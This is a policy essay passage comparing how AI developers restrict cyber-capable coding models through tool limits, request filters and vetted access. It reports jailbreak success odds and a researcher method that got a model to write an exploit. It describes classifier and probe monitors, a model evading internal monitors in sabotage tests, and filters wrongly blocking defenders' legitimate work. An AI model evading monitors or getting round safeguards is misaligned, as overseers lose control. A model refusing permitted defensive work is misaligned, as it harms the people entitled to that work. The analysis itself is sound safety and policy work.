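Independent researchers may have a record of past work but no employer to support an application. Sean Heelan found the logoff flaw in Linux's file server with ordinary API access, and a blogger who reran AISLE's scanner produced some of the best evidence on the scanner's false alarms. A careful reviewer would probably approve people with published findings like these, but someone looking for a first flaw would have nothing comparable to show.

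Even well-known organisations may lack an exemption when they need one. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model during its investigation of the July breach, after commercial models blocked its requests.

A coding product could exempt projects instead of people by allowing execution in any repository where the user has permission to publish changes. GitHub can confirm that permission automatically. This would cover the volunteer maintainer and most ordinary developers without asking them to apply, but not independent researchers, who usually study other people's code. An attacker could also copy a target into their own repository, so the product would have to recognise copies. But honest developers also copy public projects into their own repositories before they propose a fix, so blocking execution in all copies would block them too.

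## Tool limits compared with request filters and vetted access

In 2026, the leading AI companies mostly left code execution, network access and long runs in their coding products and restricted requests and users instead. A request filter blocks a request that looks harmful or passes it to a weaker model. Vetted access gives fuller capabilities to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate levels of access.

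### How OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, to the general public with its tools. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes a public version that reviews code and patches flaws but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

Part of that restriction comes from training. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't measure how often Astra refuses ordinary security questions, or how often a persistent attacker would fail. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

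OpenAI has further safeguards against people who keep trying. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check for signs of misuse while the model works, and some analyze its internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI also looks for abuse afterwards. For accounts it considers risky, it can make Astra refuse more kinds of requests, including some with legitimate uses.

Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, another set of classifiers checks its reasoning and actions and can stop the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends. OpenAI built these classifiers mainly to catch a model that exceeds its instructions. It warns that they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks that don't appear related to security.

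This kind of monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and in certain sabotage tests it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI told it to. A network ban doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the model's reasoning.

Vetted users get broader access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. In May, when Daybreak used GPT-5.5, verified defenders got a configuration that refused fewer requests than the standard one, according to TensorFeed. By September the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced security skills to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Blue. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi lists confirming vulnerabilities and analysing malware among the permitted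 uses. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### How Anthropic split Fable from Mythos

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations can apply for it through the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

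Fable's cyber filter works in two stages, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A probe checks the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything the probe flags. Blocked cyber requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 launched in June, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

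According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 blocked requests to build exploit chains, which the company considered harmful, and requests to find vulnerabilities, which it considered ambiguous. It also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gets only low-risk help.

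Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and judged that the method exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

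Two months later, when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic began letting all users search source code for flaws (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). It still sent requests for exploits, penetration tests or work on compiled programs to Opus 4.8. This boundary fits the evidence that open-weight models lag much further behind at building exploits than at finding flaws.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Claude's chat product, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

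The 55% figure comes from counting blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. A filter can block less because it makes fewer mistakes or because it lets more harmful requests through, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean fewer mistakes. The count also doesn't show how many legitimate requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

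Cyber filters can interfere with work that has nothing to do with security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may account for some of the difference. A tool limit that removed the shell would lower scores far more, because the benchmark tests agents at a command line.

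### Defenders who get blocked

The photo organiser's maintainer has good reason to ask an AI coding product to check the picture-reading code for memory errors. Somebody planning to attack the organiser's users would submit the same request and the same code, so a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them.

In a November 2026 post, the blogger techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own project. Claude Code found an oversight with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. An exemption from the safeguards would have required waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

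Matt Suiche, a security veteran, complained in June that asking Fable to write secure code could get a user moved to the weaker model, according to poweredbyai.app's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*. Suiche suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Anthropic's two-stage design is more elaborate than keyword matching, but it can still mistake good programming practice for security work.

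Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, summarises interviews in which researchers said that even after vetting, the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that for unvetted users, the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task.

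Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, argued that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter that refuses proof-of-concept exploits therefore hinders the same step as a ban on running code, but the filter leaves the shell available for everything else.

Request filters hardly affect some researchers, and tool limits in cloud products would barely affect them either. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said that his colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly to work out what compiled programs do. They prefer local models for finding flaws and building exploits, because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and the company doesn't want to send it to an outside service.

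Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. It advises security teams to measure how often that happens and suggests, among other measures, automatically sending refused requests to a model they control. That would restore the defenders' capability, but the AI developer could no longer see the work.

None of these accounts gives a rate of wrongful blocks, and people with a complaint are the most likely to speak up. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions doesn't contradict them, because it averages over all users. A filter could leave nearly all programmers unaffected and still block a security engineer several times a day.

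### The three approaches side by side

| | Tool limit | Request filter | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to recognise | Code execution, network use or a run that exceeds a cap | A harmful purpose in the request or the model's work | A real identity and a legitimate purpose |
| What it misses | Flaws found by reading, and tests the attacker runs by hand | Harmful work that looks like ordinary programming | Misuse by approved people |
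| Whom it burdens | Everyone who needs the tool | People whose work resembles an attack, especially defenders | People who can't qualify or can't wait |
| How it fails | The attacker continues more slowly | A prompt that gets past it may work repeatedly | One wrong approval gives an attacker the full capability |
| Where it works | Mainly the developer's own products | Those products and the API | Those products and the API |

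A product can detect a shell command far more reliably than it can detect malicious intent. Judging intent is difficult partly because, when malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. It would block 90 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of its blocks would be mistakes. The filter would still allow about 99% of legitimate requests, whereas a tool limit would apply to every user.

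These safeguards also differ in how much an attacker gains by getting around them. An attacker who evades an execution ban by copying commands into a terminal still has to spend time on each test, whereas a successful jailbreak can remove the obstacle entirely for one type of request. Anthropic distinguishes these narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June, but said that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible.

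According to paddo, Anthropic found that passing blocked requests to older models made Fable 5.1 slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Vetting can fail to keep outsiders out. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that outsiders once reached the restricted Mythos Preview, partly by using a contractor's access. Vetting can also fail when the company can't check the required fact. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order lasted until 30 June.

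### Granting tools according to trust

Combining these approaches can offset the weaknesses of each. For example, a product can let everyone run code but reserve exploit work for vetted users, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in September. Ordinary developers can still run their tests, and maintainers can at least look for flaws and fix them.

Confirming a vulnerability is hard to separate from exploiting it. For example, a maintainer who has crashed a photo organiser with a long caption might want to know whether the overflow reaches the return address, to judge how urgent the repair is. A product could reasonably allow crash tests but block attempts to defeat the system's memory defences, which few ordinary programmers need to make. This limit would do little against an attacker who breaks into a live system with a default password, because that requires no exploit.

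For live systems, a developer could give trusted accounts more network access and longer runs. New accounts might start with a network allowlist and one-hour runs, and the developer could loosen both limits after an identity check or several months of normal use. Most coding sessions would never reach the time limit, so the restriction would fall mainly on long network attacks. But a patient attacker could build up a clean history or steal an account with one, and an honest newcomer with a large migration to run would have to wait.

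OpenAI's stricter treatment of risky accounts suggests the reverse arrangement, in which users start with full tools and lose some when the filter flags a request. The product could answer an ambiguous request in text and switch off the shell and network for that session. techtipsy would then have got the one-line fix and tested it by hand. If the filter flagged 5% of sessions, this would restrict 50 in every 1,000, while a general tool limit would restrict all 1,000.

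If a filter decides when to remove tools, an attacker whose requests look ordinary would keep all of them. Removing tools is also not enough when a user asks for an exploit, because the text itself is dangerous. The developer would still need to refuse those requests, but could respond to flagged code review and debugging requests by removing tools instead.

Anthropic also lets Enterprise customers have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. They receive the model's findings but can't give it instructions, according to paddo. This helps companies that want their code checked, but not volunteers without an Enterprise plan. An attacker with such a plan might still learn about flaws in somebody else's code, but couldn't direct the model to build an attack from them.

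### Tools and autonomy in the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats tools and autonomy as possible sources of risk, but its examples of safeguards don't include withholding them. Developers can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act or choose another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement.

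The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models and is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, names automated vulnerability discovery in its description of cyber risks. Its list of risk sources includes a model's ability to use tools and operate autonomously and, separately, the tools it has access to, how far its work can run in parallel, and how much human oversight it has. The last three roughly match what a product would restrict by banning the shell or network, limiting simultaneous runs, and capping unsupervised work.

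The chapter's suggested safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The list is open-ended, so a developer could also propose a tool limit. The developer would have to show that the limit was appropriate for how it distributes the model and robust against people trying to get around it.

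The code could also make a tool limit harder to lift. Developers who follow it have to update their risk report when something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety, and the code lists access to additional tools as one example. If the change is deliberate, they have to finish a full risk assessment before releasing it. A developer that had justified a release by keeping network access off would therefore need another full assessment before turning it on for trusted accounts, unless the original one covered those accounts.

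A developer that also sells the model through an API could not test only the restricted product. The code requires evaluators to match the tools and surrounding software expected in real use, and to draw at least as much capability from the model as likely misusers could. The developer would therefore have to test the model with access to a shell.
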